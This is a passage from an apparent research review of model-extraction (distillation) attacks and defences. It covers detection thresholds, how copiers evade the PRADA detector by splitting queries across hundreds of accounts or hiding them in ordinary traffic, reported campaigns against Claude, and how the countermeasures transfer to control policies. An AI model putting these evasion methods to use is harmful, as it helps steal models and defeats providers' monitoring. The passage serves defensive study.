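The defence depends on spotting the copier early. None of 8,242 legitimate queries triggered it at the chosen suspicion-score threshold of 0.6, though heavy legitimate users scored as high as 0.57. Raising the threshold to 0.7 delayed detection from the 5th query to the 115th and removed the benefit. The score also depends on how much of the budget the copier has already used, which a real owner would have to guess. Copiers who split 500 queries across 20 sessions lost only 1.1 points of agreement, less than the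 variation between runs. Copiers who used a fixed list of questions were also nearly unaffected.

In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) studied spreading queries across accounts in more detail, using a classifier of handwritten digits instead of a language model. They tested PRADA, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in each account's queries, but only once the account has made at least 50. When one account made 2,500 queries, PRADA caught 46% of them without false alarms. When the same queries were split among 400 accounts, each made only six or seven, and PRADA caught none. Those accounts could have made 49 queries each, or 19,600 in total, without triggering a test.

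Pooling all the accounts raised the detection rate to 83%, again without false alarms. The copiers then hid their queries among ordinary ones, which made up 99% of the traffic. The detector still caught 99% of the copying queries, but 99 of every 100 alarms were false, about the same result as flagging every query. Hiding 2,500 queries this way takes about 250,000 in total. That would be a serious expense for a copier who had to pay for them all, but not for someone who resells access and can use customers' requests as cover.

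### Reported campaigns

Reports of real copying describe this kind of traffic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's breakdown as over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. One reseller network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary requests.

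*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign in June. Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages only about 26 exchanges a day per account, so volume per account alone would not distinguish a copier from a busy customer. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

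Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying in 2025. OpenAI gave no detailed account, according to Tom's Hardware. Javaheri and colleagues say the 2025 allegations against DeepSeek drew a rebuttal and then resurfaced. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic told Fox News that the laboratories' gains were substantial but it couldn't measure them precisely.

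The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. Some details are doubtful, such as the claim that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, since both models came out after that period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

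The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. Ordinary customers would still get normal answers, so this could harm a copy more than it harms the owner's service. But the owner has to identify the right accounts, and a mistake would give a legitimate customer worse answers. The agencies also say that the copiers have systems that check response quality to detect such countermeasures.

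### What carries over to control policies

The idea of aiming the randomness could carry over directly to CRoP. When a state has several candidate actions, the owner could choose the one that would most mislead a proxy copier, instead of drawing one uniformly. The owner's loss would stay within the same bound, because every candidate must still be within ρ of the best action. No published work seems to have tested this, and it would make no difference in CartPole, where a state never has more than one candidate.

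Rewriting traces and altering answers for suspected copiers carry over only to policies that answer queries, not to a robot that works in public.

The value of checking answers depends on the task. Someone who has a simulator and is copying a game-playing policy is in much the same position as someone copying a mathematics model, because both can easily practise and measure the result. Practice on a physical robot is more expensive, so a poor copy is harder to repair by further training. A robot's movements also show its decisions but not any written reasoning behind them, so an observer has less to learn from.

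Delay also matters more when observations are scarce. In a two-action task at δ = 0.7, CRoP increases the number of observations an imitator needs roughly sixfold. Someone who can collect 151 million exchanges could manage that, but someone who has to film a single robot at work might need six months of recording instead of one.
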